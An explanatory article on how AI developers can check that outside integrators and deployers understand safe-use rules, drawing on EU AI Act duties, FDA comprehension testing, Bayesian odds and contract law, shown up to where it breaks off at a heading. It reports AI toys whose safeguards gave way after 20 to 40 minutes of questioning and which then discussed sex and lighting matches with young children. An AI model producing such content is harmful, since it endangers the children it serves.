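# How AI developers can check that outside deployers and integrators have understood safe-use training

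## Who the outside deployers are and what it means to verify their understanding

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that train large AI models sell access to outside organisations, which use the models in products such as tutoring apps, customer-service agents and talking toys. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds it into a product, and the deployer runs the product. The same firm is often both integrator and deployer. Developers publish safe-use materials for these firms, such as usage policies, instructions, model documentation and sometimes courses. Verifying understanding means finding out whether the people who build and run the products understand what those materials require of them.

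Much of a finished product's safety depends on choices that the AI developer does not make. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had explained how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex. OpenAI, whose model ran the bear, suspended FoloToy. According to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's rules on protecting minors apply to every customer using its API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The rules therefore applied to FoloToy, but the statement does not establish whether anyone there had read them, or had understood that a bear for small children needs more protection than the model comes with.

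### The supply chain

A long chain runs from the developer to a cloud reseller (a computing company that offers other firms' models alongside its own services), then to an integrator, a deployer and the end user. Many chains are shorter, because an integrator can open an account with the developer directly, and a deployer with its own programmers needs no integrator.

| Party | What it receives | Whom it typically has a contract with |
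|---|---|---|
| Developer | Payment, and some view of the traffic if the model runs on its servers | The reseller, or the integrator directly |
| Cloud reseller | The right to offer the model, with the developer's policies and documentation | The developer and the integrator |
| Integrator | Access to the model, and the safe-use materials | The reseller or the developer, and the deployer |
| Deployer | A finished product, and whatever instructions the integrator writes or passes on | The integrator |
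| End user | The product's screens and notices | The deployer, or a school or parent acting for a child |

Each contract usually covers only two adjacent companies in the supply chain. A deployer that buys a finished product may therefore have no agreement with the developer, and may know the safe-use materials only through the integrator's account. If a reseller sits between the developer and the integrator, the integrator may also have signed only the reseller's terms. How much of the developer's policy those terms include varies by contract.

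EU law divides the chain differently. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity. A company that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand is therefore both a provider and a deployer, and the firm that wrote the code may be only its contractor. A "distributor" is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available. Because this definition covers systems, not models, it fits a shop selling AI toys better than a cloud company reselling bare access to a model.

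Developers may know very little about who deploys their models. Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes a test in which PIRG researchers signed up as customers of five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children. Without such a list, the developer does not know which deployers' understanding of safe use to check.

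OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the toy firm Alilo and was still investigating whether the firm was sending traffic through its API at all. This account is second-hand, from Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, which summarises a story from the news site Ars Technica.

### The homework chatbot

The rest of the discussion uses an invented case. A consultancy builds a homework-help chatbot for 10- to 13-year-olds on a developer's model. A school-services company runs the chatbot and offers it to schools. The consultancy has an account with the developer. The school-services company has a contract with the consultancy but not with the developer.

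The rules in this case follow Anthropic's. Anthropic bars under-18s from its own consumer apps, but *Updating our Usage Policy* explains that other organisations may build products for minors if they agree to add certain safety features and to disclose that the product uses AI. It gives tutoring as one example of a worthwhile use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets additional guidelines for such products, which contain three points the chatbot's builders must understand.

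Organisations that offer Anthropic's models to children must add age safeguards themselves. Anthropic lists age verification, content filtering, and monitoring and reporting among the possible measures. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the child types anything, but it warns that such aids can fail and should be used alongside the organisation's own measures. An engineer who adds only the prompt has misunderstood this requirement.

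The builders must also make the chatbot tell children that they are talking to an AI system. The developer does not handle compliance with child-safety and privacy law for the builders. They must comply themselves with laws such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in the United States, and state publicly that they do.

The first point is probably the easiest to get wrong. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* explains that Anthropic's own safeguards are not enough, because whoever builds a product controls its design, its users and the content that passes through it, and so is best placed to handle the risks particular to it. But Anthropic does train its models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, and it does monitor traffic, so a busy engineer could reasonably conclude that Anthropic has dealt with child safety.

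PIRG's toy tests of November 2026 illustrate how thin safeguards can fail. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that two of the seven toys, both on sale for children as young as three, began by treating the speaker as a child and ended in sexually explicit talk. Under extended questioning, one toy's safeguards began to fail after about 20 minutes and the other's after 30 to 40. Cross blamed toy makers for putting insufficient guardrails on chatbots designed for adults. The tests cannot show why they did so. The makers may have misunderstood their obligations, or they may have understood them and chosen to save money.

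### From delivery to conduct

Between the developer's publishing a rule and the chatbot's obeying it lie six steps, and each can leave its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that could exist | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | An email receipt or server log showing that the guidelines reached the consultancy | Nobody opens them |
| Opened | A page-view or course log | The reader skims, or leaves the page open and goes to lunch |
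| Acknowledged | A signature, a ticked box, a declaration | The signer has not read the text |
| Recalled | Correct answers about the rules, from memory | The person can repeat a rule without seeing where it applies |
| Understood | Sound decisions on unfamiliar cases, with reasons | Someone else decides, or cost and deadlines win |
| Applied | An inspection or test of the running chatbot | A later update removes the safeguard |

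Evidence that a deployer has reached one step does not show that they have reached the next. Suppose the consultancy's lead engineer opens the guidelines, ticks the box, and can recite the warning that the child-safety prompt is not infallible. A month later the school-services company asks for a voice version, but the content filter works only on typed text. The log, the ticked box and the recitation don't show whether the engineer understands the guidelines well enough to recognise that the voice version lacks an age safeguard.

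It is also risky to infer understanding from a working safeguard. The chatbot might have a working age check because the consultancy reused a template from an earlier project, and nobody on the present team could explain what it is for. The check protects children for now, but a programmer who does not know its purpose may remove it the first time a school complains that sign-up is slow. Different people may also handle different steps. For example, a legal officer may open and acknowledge the guidelines while the engineer who writes the filter never sees them.

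### How far a result should move an estimate

Evidence that falls short of establishing something can still count for something. A signature might make understanding a little more probable, and a good answer to a hard question might make it much more probable. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the person understood than if they did not:

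likelihood ratio = P(result, if the person understood) ÷ P(result, if the person did not)

The updating rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, uses odds in place of probabilities. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the result came in, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

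In a made-up example, 90% of people who understand a rule pass a pass-or-fail check on it, as do 30% of those who do not understand it. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. If 40% of the people taking the check understand the rule, the prior odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. A pass raises the odds to 2/3 × 3 = 2, or 2 to 1, so the probability of understanding rises from 40% to about 67%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 100 people, 36 of the 40 who understand the rule would pass, as would 18 of the 60 who do not understand it, so 36 of the 54 people who pass would understand the rule.

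For a fail, the ratio is 1/7, because 10% of those who understand fail, compared with 70% of those who don't understand. The odds of understanding drop to 2 to 21, a probability of just under 9%. This check is more useful for identifying people who have not understood than for confirming that others have.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that a result is equally common among people who understood the training and people who didn't, so it doesn't change the odds that a deployer understood. A pass rate therefore means little by itself. If a developer announces that 95% of its deployers passed, someone still has to find out how many people who had not understood would also have passed.

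Two results can be combined by multiplying their ratios only if the first result doesn't help predict the second, both among people who understand and among people who don't. In the example, a second, independent pass would bring the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Giving the same person the same questions the next morning would add much less evidence.

The calculation also treats understanding as yes-or-no, which is tolerable for a single rule but misleading for a whole policy. The chatbot's engineer may understand disclosure but be confused about privacy law, so each point needs its own odds. The prior will often be a guess, but it still helps to keep it separate from the ratio, because two people with different priors can agree on how much a given result should change their odds.

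### What EU law asks for

The EU is the only region with a binding AI literacy duty for organisations in general, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026). Three articles of the AI Act concern whether deployers understand the systems they run, but two of them cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

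The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and "comprehensible to deployers". They must cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances (including misuse) in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 13 sets a standard for the instructions but does not require the provider to check whether any deployer has understood them.

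Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to use them according to the instructions, and to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of either requirement, as the copy in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Deployers must also tell the provider about serious incidents and certain risks, but they need not prove to the provider that their staff were competent.

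Neither article's duties apply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Commentary from 2025 often gives the old date of August 2026. The homework chatbot may not be subject to these duties, since Velasco and colleagues treat ordinary chatbots as having only transparency obligations. A version that marked pupils' work might be, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating learning outcomes.

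Article 4, on AI literacy, is already in force and is not limited to high-risk systems. From 2 February 2025 it required providers and deployers of AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and anyone else operating AI for them, had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 took effect on 27 July, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but under a new sentence they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

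Even under the stricter wording, the European Commission had read the duty mildly. Its *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers first released in May 2025, says there is no obligation to measure employees' knowledge and no need for a certificate; an internal record of training is enough. (Spain's AI agency hosts the same answers in AESIA's *Article 4*.) But it also says that relying on a system's instructions, or asking staff to read them, might in many cases be "ineffective and insufficient", and that for high-risk systems relying on the instructions is plainly not enough. In terms of the six steps, the Commission doubted that opening a document leads to understanding, but it did not require anyone to check.

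It is slightly unclear whether the Commission has revised these answers since the amendment. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, a business blog post of 31 August, says they were last updated on 27 July 2026 and quotes the line about certificates as still current. Velasco and colleagues, writing six days earlier, cite a version of 19 November 2025, but they describe the amendment as a provisional agreement, so they were probably working from an older copy. Clemens does not quote the answer about measuring knowledge, but it would be odd if the Commission had made that answer stricter just as legislators relaxed the article it explains.

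National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats in *AI literacy* that organisations need no certification and may design their own measures. It also warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly where harm results, and advises organisations to keep good records. A firm that follows this advice will have a record of who attended which training, which is useful in a dispute but weak evidence that anyone learned anything. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves Article 4's purpose.

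### Employers and suppliers

Article 4 covers staff and "other persons" who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, and the European Commission gave a contractor, a service provider and a client as examples. Including clients would matter here because a developer's deployers are its clients. Lawyers doubt that Article 4 requires much of organisations for their clients. Travers Smith called the Commission's reading surprising and expected the law to require more of an organisation for its employees than for groups outside its direct control. Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* found it unclear why or how a firm would be responsible for its clients' literacy, and advised organisations to start with the people they control. It also noted that firms had begun to pass training requirements down the chain by contract.

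The doubt is about authority, meaning the power to order someone to do something and to penalise refusal. The consultancy's director has this authority over the lead engineer. The director knows the engineer's name and can set a test, read the answers, and move the engineer to other work if the answers are poor. The developer knows only an account and a billing address. It can ask the consultancy to have its engineers tested, but the consultancy can decline, or agree and send only the person who is good at tests.

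The developer instead has a contract and some powers, such as control over access to the model. Anthropic states that it periodically audits organisations that serve minors, that it may ask those with many violations to put the safeguards in place, and that it may suspend or close their accounts if they do not. These powers apply to the product and the account, but they do not require any particular engineer to answer questions, and they work only on customers the developer can identify. After OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the toy maker kept advertising access to GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said the ban still held. Futurism could not determine whether FoloToy was making a false claim, had opened a new account under another name, or was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without OpenAI's servers.

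The school-services company is even further removed from the developer, which has no contract with it. If a head teacher complains that the age check locks out half a class, and a support worker at the company can switch the check off, that worker's understanding of the rule may matter more to the children than the engineer's.

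## Deciding who must understand what, and making the materials testable

Developers address their usage policies to whole organisations. A support worker who can switch off the chatbot's age check would probably not realise the policy applied to them, and a developer listing people to train would probably leave that worker out. Before anyone can check understanding, someone has to turn the policy into a short list of requirements, each about one person's decision and each one that the person can clearly meet or fail.

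### From harms to statements

A nurse who misreads a medical device can harm a patient even when the device works as designed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises device makers to identify "critical tasks", those that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or skips them, in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Much the same procedure works for an AI product. The developer or integrator lists the ways the deployment could hurt someone, identifies the decision that would prevent each harm and the role that makes it, and writes down what a person in that role must know or do.

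The FDA suggests two kinds of analysis for finding such tasks. Fault tree analysis starts from a harm and works back to its causes. For example, a child hears sexual content because someone released a voice version of the chatbot without extending the filter to speech. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts start from what users do and work out what would happen if they did it wrong. Someone who went through the chatbot's settings page this way would come to the age-check switch and ask who can turn it off. The FDA also wants makers to watch people use the device, because use errors often surprise the analysts.

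The FDA ranks tasks by how bad the harm would be and largely ignores how likely the error is, since nobody can estimate that well in advance. Engineers' sense of what matters may also be a poor guide. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked 86 practitioners to rate the importance of eight kinds of AI failure. Irresponsible or unintended use of the software was rated lowest, at 4.21 out of 5, yet it figured in 30.9% of the 874 cases they took from a public database of AI incidents. The database is not a random sample of failures, but this mismatch is a good reason to read incident reports and complaint files before settling the list of harms.

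For the homework chatbot, a first list might look like this:

| Possible harm | Decision that prevents it | Who takes it | What that person must know or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child hears sexual or violent content | Whether to release a feature that accepts a new kind of input | Lead engineer at the consultancy | Check that the content filter covers the new input, and hold the release if it does not |
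| A child believes the chatbot is a person | What the chatbot tells the child about itself | Engineer who writes the model's instructions | Make the chatbot disclose that it is an AI system, whatever name or character it has |
| The product collects children's data unlawfully | Whether to accept the developer's terms and launch | Director who accepts the terms | Name the privacy laws that apply, and the person who has checked the product against each |
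| Children under 10 use a chatbot that nobody designed for them | Whether to switch off the age check when a school complains | Support worker at the school-services company | Leave the check on and pass the complaint to the consultancy |
| A child reports a disturbing answer and nobody acts | How to sort incoming complaints | Complaints handler at the school-services company | Send any report of sexual or violent content to the safety contact the same day |

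The first three rows follow from the developer's guidelines for products that serve minors. The developer could hardly have written the other two, because it does not know that the school-services company has a support desk or that the desk has that switch. The consultancy has to write those two rows and hand them over with the product.

A bad statement for the first row would be "The consultancy understands that the model may produce content unsuitable for children." It names no person and no decision, and everyone at the consultancy could agree with it and still release the voice version. "The engineer knows that the child-safety prompt can fail" is somewhat better because a question could test it, but the engineer could pass by reciting the guidelines.

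A good statement would be: "When a school asks for a voice version and the content filter works only on typed text, the lead engineer holds the release until the filter covers speech, and can explain why the developer's own safeguards are not enough." Two people marking the engineer's answer would probably agree on whether it met this standard. The explanation matters because an engineer who refuses every request would also hold the release. Pairing the statement with a case where the right decision is to go ahead, such as a new colour scheme, helps for the same reason.

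The list should stay short. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises companies to test only the major messages about safe and effective use. The company chooses these messages before the study begins. For the most important ones, it also sets a target for the share of readers who must understand them, based on how serious a misunderstanding would be. The consultancy's developer might set a 95% target for the rule about content filters and no target for the section on how to request a higher usage limit.

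### Why a firm cannot understand as a unit

The consultancy can accept the developer's terms as a company, but particular people have to understand them. The director who accepts the terms may know the disclosure rule, while the engineer who writes the model's instructions tells the chatbot to be "Miss Taylor, a friendly maths teacher". The person who receives a confused parent's complaint works for another company.

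Specialisation makes this normal. Nine of the 16 developers whose interviews Gao and colleagues analysed described working with other teams or outside experts to deal with possible AI failures. One of them, asked about sensitive customer data, said they had no expertise in privacy and simply stopped whenever the legal or compliance team said no. This is sensible as long as the engineer recognises which changes to take to the lawyers. The engineer doesn't need to know children's privacy law, but does need to know something like "Before the app stores a new kind of information about pupils, ask the legal officer." The legal officer has to know what the app already stores. If the engineer never asks, the product can break the law even if both are competent in their own fields.

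An average score for the firm hides this. If 19 of 20 employees pass a test but the one who fails controls the age check, the 95% pass rate gives little assurance that the check will be run properly. And if three people each have an independent 80% chance of understanding their own part, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

The FDA treats device users as separate groups whenever they perform different tasks or differ in ways that would affect their use of the device, so installers, maintenance staff and clinicians may each need their own test. In a two-person consultancy, one person may hold several of the roles, but the list still works because each statement is tied to a decision, and whoever makes that decision must understand the statement.

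### What researchers have found in the materials

Not every developer's documentation contains enough for this exercise. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 models that users had downloaded most from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, the page that describes a model to its users. But only 75.2% had fields specific to safety, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. (Whether such a policy binds anyone who downloads the model depends on the licence.)

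A model's popularity had almost no relation to how much safety documentation it had, while its developer mattered far more. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy, so an integrator could read everything that comes with a Qwen model without learning of it.

Chae and colleagues also object to warnings such as "may generate harmful content" that don't explain how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail. An integrator cannot base a decision on such a warning. The researchers measured safety content by searching for keywords, but a card can contain the word "bias" without saying anything useful about it, and a card with none of the keywords might still give clear instructions. The sample leaves out models that developers offer only through an API, like the one in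 the homework chatbot. The count also doesn't show whether anybody read the cards or what they understood from them.

Some of the vagueness comes from the writers' own uncertainty. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms and examined documentation by nine of them. One participant described predicting misuse as largely guesswork, because anyone can download the model. Another asked why anyone would want to share their model's weaknesses. Participants were also unsure whose job it was to report bias. One saw no need to report it, because the training data was public and someone else might be checking.

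One of the model cards warned that the system was not appropriate for users under 18 and that its output might include mature themes. A consultancy building for 10- to 13-year-olds would understand every word and still not know whether the warning ruled the project out or whether a content filter would be enough.

The writers had some discouraging evidence of how people used their documentation. One said that users of his model often skipped it and asked for quick recommendations on Discord, a chat service. Another had documented ethical considerations at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. However, writers hear only from users who get in touch, and a reader who understood that section would have had little reason to write. Tang and colleagues did not interview people specifically as readers.

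Gao and colleagues studied developers who build software on existing models, a group closer to the readers. In their survey, poor documentation tied with staff shortages as the highest-rated challenge, at 4.26 out of 5, and 79% of respondents agreed that they had trouble interpreting policies on managing risk. One interviewee described a rule against using an "untrusted third-party library" that did not make clear what counted as untrusted, so the interviewee's team sometimes had to decide for itself. Nobody could fairly test an engineer on a rule like this, because two careful engineers could reach opposite decisions without either having misread it.

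Only five of the 16 interviewees described looking up information about a model's ethical and robustness problems. Eight relied on the companies that supplied models, data or services to have taken precautions. One said of choosing Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." The chatbot's engineer might make the same mistake about the developer's own safeguards.

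The survey cannot show how common it is to skip the documentation, because the researchers asked only about practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, and reading about the model was not one of them. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers did not test anyone's understanding. Some people who called the documentation poor may not have read much of it.

EU rules deal mainly with the information developers must supply. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give firms that build on their models the necessary documentation, and any clarifications these firms require, within 14 days. The standard form covers intended and approved uses, as well as matters such as model size, training data and energy consumption. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the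 Code of Practice* (2025) lists no step at which the developer checks that the recipient has understood. Developers could still keep a record of requests for clarification to see which passages confuse people.

### Trying the materials on sample readers

When deployers don't follow a rule, the developer needs to test the guidelines on other readers to learn whether the deployers were careless or the guidelines were confusing. If careful people with the guidelines in front of them would also release the voice version, the developer should rewrite the guidelines before blaming anyone. The FDA's guidance for medical devices and for medicine labels describes how to run such a test, and most of the advice also applies to AI guidelines.

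Test readers should resemble the people who will use the materials. For the engineers' guidelines, this means engineers from small software firms who have never worked on child safety. The developer's own staff should not take part. To reduce bias, the FDA excludes a manufacturer's employees from final device tests in nearly all cases, and it recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Label studies must also include enough people with low literacy to report their results separately. The nearest equivalent here might be engineers who read English as a second language.

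Sample readers should get the final text and the same training real deployers get. The FDA wants a gap between training and testing, from an hour to a day or more, because people forget. If deployers would have the guidelines at hand while they work, the sample readers should have them too, but nobody should steer them to the right page.

Most of the questions should describe a situation and ask for a decision. In one FDA example, a man with diabetes wants to take a certain drug. The interviewer asks whether this is okay and then asks why, since guessing would give the right answer half the time. A similar question about the chatbot would describe the school's request for voice, ask whether to release it, and ask for the reason. The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick it because it sounds responsible.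 "Ask the legal team" would tempt engineers in the same way.

The interviewer writes down wrong answers word for word and asks what led to them. The developer uses these answers to revise the text, then tests it again. The FDA does not accept a manufacturer's claim that rewritten instructions have dealt with a serious use error unless new test data show that the rewritten version works.

Even after much preparation, a label can fall short. The FDA describes a study of a proposed label for over-the-counter naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The researchers set a threshold for each of eight main measures of comprehension, then interviewed 710 people, about a third of whom had low literacy. The label met six of the eight thresholds.

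A developer whose readers keep failing may do better to change the product. The FDA ranks written warnings and training last as ways to reduce risk, after safer design and built-in protection, because people forget training and may not have the instructions at hand. A developer could, for instance, automatically apply its child-safety prompt to every account that declares a product for minors. The engineer would then have one less thing to remember but would still have no filter for speech.

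A good trial result can show only that people who read the guidelines are able to understand them. The FDA states that label comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior". Sample readers have agreed to read the text and know that questions will follow, while the chatbot's engineer may be reading it in a hurry before a launch. If the sample readers do well and the deployers do badly, the developer should look at whether the deployers read the guidelines at all, and at what complying would have required of them.

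### How many readers

Suppose 15 engineers try the question about the voice version and none of them gets it wrong. The true failure rate, among all engineers like them, could still be quite high. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent readers all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

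For 15 readers this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%, so the developer cannot rule out that more than one engineer in six would release the unfiltered voice version. To bring the limit down to 5%, the developer needs 59 readers with no failures, or 93 with one failure.

For label studies, the FDA recommends a stricter two-sided 95% interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula. The table compares the two calculations.

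| Readers, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (one-sided 95%) | Upper limit under the FDA's stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 12% |
| 59 | 5% | 6% |
| 72 | 4% | 5% |

The FDA accepts only 15 people per group for devices because these tests are meant to find faults in the design and, it says, not to measure how often an error occurs. It cites a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then drew smaller groups from them at random, 100 times for each group size. Groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Groups of five averaged about 86%, but the worst of them found only 55%.

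These percentages depend on how common each problem is. A group of 15 readers has about a 96% chance of revealing a misunderstanding that affects one reader in five, but only a 54% chance of revealing one that affects one in 20. So it makes sense to use groups of about 15 while the text is changing, and to save the larger group for the final version and the few statements where a mistake could seriously hurt a child. Testing three roles with 59 readers each requires 177 people, which is feasible for a large developer but not for the consultancy.

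The formula also assumes that the readers are a random sample of the people who need to understand the text, and that they do not influence one another. Fifty-nine volunteers from a developer's most loyal customers would not be a random or typical sample. Even a perfect trial only tests the text, so the developer still would not know whether the consultancy's lead engineer has understood it.

### When a coding agent does the reading

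All of this assumes that the engineer reads the documentation. Increasingly, a coding agent reads it instead. A coding agent is an AI program that looks up instructions, writes code and runs it. When the engineer asks it to add the developer's model to the homework app, the agent selects which pages to read and produces a working integration.

The best figures on how common this is come from companies that host documentation websites for other firms. Yang (2026) reports that agents' share of traffic at one of them, Mintlify, rose from 15.2% at the start of 2026 to 66% in July. Mintlify's own counter for November shows 221.9 million agent requests and 62.2 million human visits, which puts agents at 78%. A rival host, GitBook (2026), analysed 61.2 million page views from 27 April to 3 May. It attributed 38.9% to AI agents, 36.2% to people and most of the rest to crawlers, which are programs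 that copy pages in bulk. Counting only agents and people, agents accounted for 51.8% of views.

Both companies sell to firms that want agents to find their documentation, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers. The measurements are also rough. Mintlify's November figure compares agents' requests with people's visits, and one visit can include several pages. Wang (2026), in *The state of agent traffic in documentation (March 2026)*, sorted requests by the label that each program sends to identify itself, so an agent using an ordinary browser could be counted as a person. Mintlify's web totals also undercount agents' reading because they exclude what agents read through a separate kind of connection to the documentation. None of the figures show what share of integrations agents write, or how often they open a usage policy rather than a technical reference. But the rise is too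 steep, and too similar at the two companies, for a developer to assume that a page view came from a person.

That weakens page views as evidence that anyone at a deployer has read the rules. In a made-up example, 80% of engineers who understand the child-safety guidelines have opened the page, as have 40% of those who don't, so a page view has a likelihood ratio of 2. If each engineer also has a coding agent that opens the page 90% of the time, whether or not the engineer understands the guidelines, and the log doesn't distinguish the agent's views from the engineer's, there will be a logged view for 98% of the engineers who understand and 94% of those who don't. The ratio falls to 1.04, which makes a view almost worthless as evidence of understanding. The absence of a view still has a ratio of 1/3, as before, so it remains a reason for doubt, but it becomes much rarer.

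Reading time has become less reliable in a similar way. Mintlify puts the average human visit at 4 minutes 19 seconds, while agents leave within milliseconds. A very short visit used to suggest that someone had glanced at the page and left. It may now mean that an agent took the whole text and gave the engineer a good summary, or that it used one line and the engineer saw none of it. Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, warns in *Agentic Engine Optimization (AEO)* (2026) that firms that design documentation only for people are overlooking a growing part of their audience. Separating agents from people in the logs would help, but it would not show what an agent told the engineer.

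Developers can adapt the materials for AI agents. An agent that fetches a plain-text copy of a page may never see a pop-up notice or a training video, so the rule about content filters should also appear in the integration instructions, next to the code that the agent will copy. A developer can then test the instructions by asking an agent to build a homework chatbot for 11-year-olds and checking whether the result has an age check and a filter for every kind of input. These trials are easy to repeat, but 59 runs without a failure with one agent would be weak evidence of how a different agent would perform, or how the same one would perform after an update.

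The list of roles also needs to change. If an agent writes the filter, the lead engineer no longer has to know how to write one, but does have to notice when it is missing. The statement in the first row of the chatbot's list might become "Shown an integration that a coding agent has written, the lead engineer finds the input that the filter does not cover, and holds the release." An engineer who has the agent find that input has not met the requirement, which is a problem for anyone testing people remotely.

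## Attestation by signature, click or declaration

The easiest way to learn whether the consultancy has understood the developer's guidelines is to ask it to declare that it has. This declaration is called an attestation, and it doesn't involve a test. Developers already collect one whenever a customer ticks the box beside the terms at sign-up.

### Four things a person can attest

The consultancy could accept the developer's terms, acknowledge that it received the guidelines, declare that it understands them, or declare a fact about the chatbot that someone else could check. These four acts prove different things, though people often call them all "sign-off".

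| Statement | What it proves | Legal use | What a false one costs the signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We accept the usage policy." | Someone with access to the account agreed | Makes the policy part of the contract | Nothing by itself, because agreeing is an act and can hardly be false; the cost comes from breaking the policy later |
| "We received the child-safety guidelines on 3 November." | The text probably reached the firm | Undercuts a later plea that the firm never saw the rules | Little, since the text usually did arrive |
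| "I have read and understood the guidelines." | The signer was willing to make the claim | Weakens a later excuse that the rules were confusing | Very little in practice, because the developer can rarely prove it false |
| "The chatbot is for 10- to 13-year-olds, and its content filter covers typed text but not speech." | The signer committed to one account of the product | Gives the developer grounds to suspend access or claim damages if the account is false | Possibly the firm's access to the model, and damages |

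Acceptance binds a firm whether or not anyone there has read the terms. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which took away her remedies if the machine did not work. The machine failed, and the court held her to the form. A developer benefits from this because it can likewise suspend the consultancy for breaking a rule that nobody there has read.

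An acknowledgement of receipt helps when a customer denies having seen the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to enforce software terms that users would have seen only if they had scrolled past the download button. A developer can avoid this dispute by recording which text it showed, to which account and when.

In law, a claim to understand something is a claim of fact. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the English judge Lord Justice Bowen called the state of a man's mind "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he conceded that it is very difficult to prove. If the engineer signs "I understand" and then releases a voice version without a speech filter, the developer might suspect that the signature was false but could not prove it from the release alone. The engineer may have understood the rule in November and forgotten it by March, or a director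 may have overruled the engineer.

A declaration about the product is much easier to prove false. Under English and US contract law, a party that relied on a false statement of an important fact can often cancel the contract and sometimes claim damages. The signer may argue that the developer never looked at the form and so did not rely on it. The developer can largely avoid that argument by making the declaration a term of the contract.

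A firm that repeats a false declaration to the public also risks being accused of deceiving consumers. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand argued in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that makers of AI toys could be deceiving consumers with unproven claims (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). One of their examples was the claim that a toy provides "academic tutoring", and the school-services company might well make the same claim about the homework chatbot. The senators asked for an investigation, and their letter does not establish that any company broke the law.

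### How far a routine signature moves the odds

Almost everyone signs, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer understands the guidelines. In a made-up example, 99% of engineers who understand the guidelines sign a statement that they do, and so do 97% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of a signature is 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. If half of the engineers understand the guidelines, a signature raises the probability that the signer understands them from 50% to about 50.5%.

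Out of 1,000 such engineers, 980 would sign, of whom 495 would understand. The other 20 would refuse, and only five of those would understand. A refusal therefore lowers the probability that an engineer understands to 25%, which makes it much stronger evidence than a signature, but only 2% of engineers would refuse. Some refusals would also come from careful people who want a lawyer to check the wording first.

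Asking everyone to sign again each January adds almost nothing, because an engineer who signed without understanding will probably do so again.

### What people read before they accept

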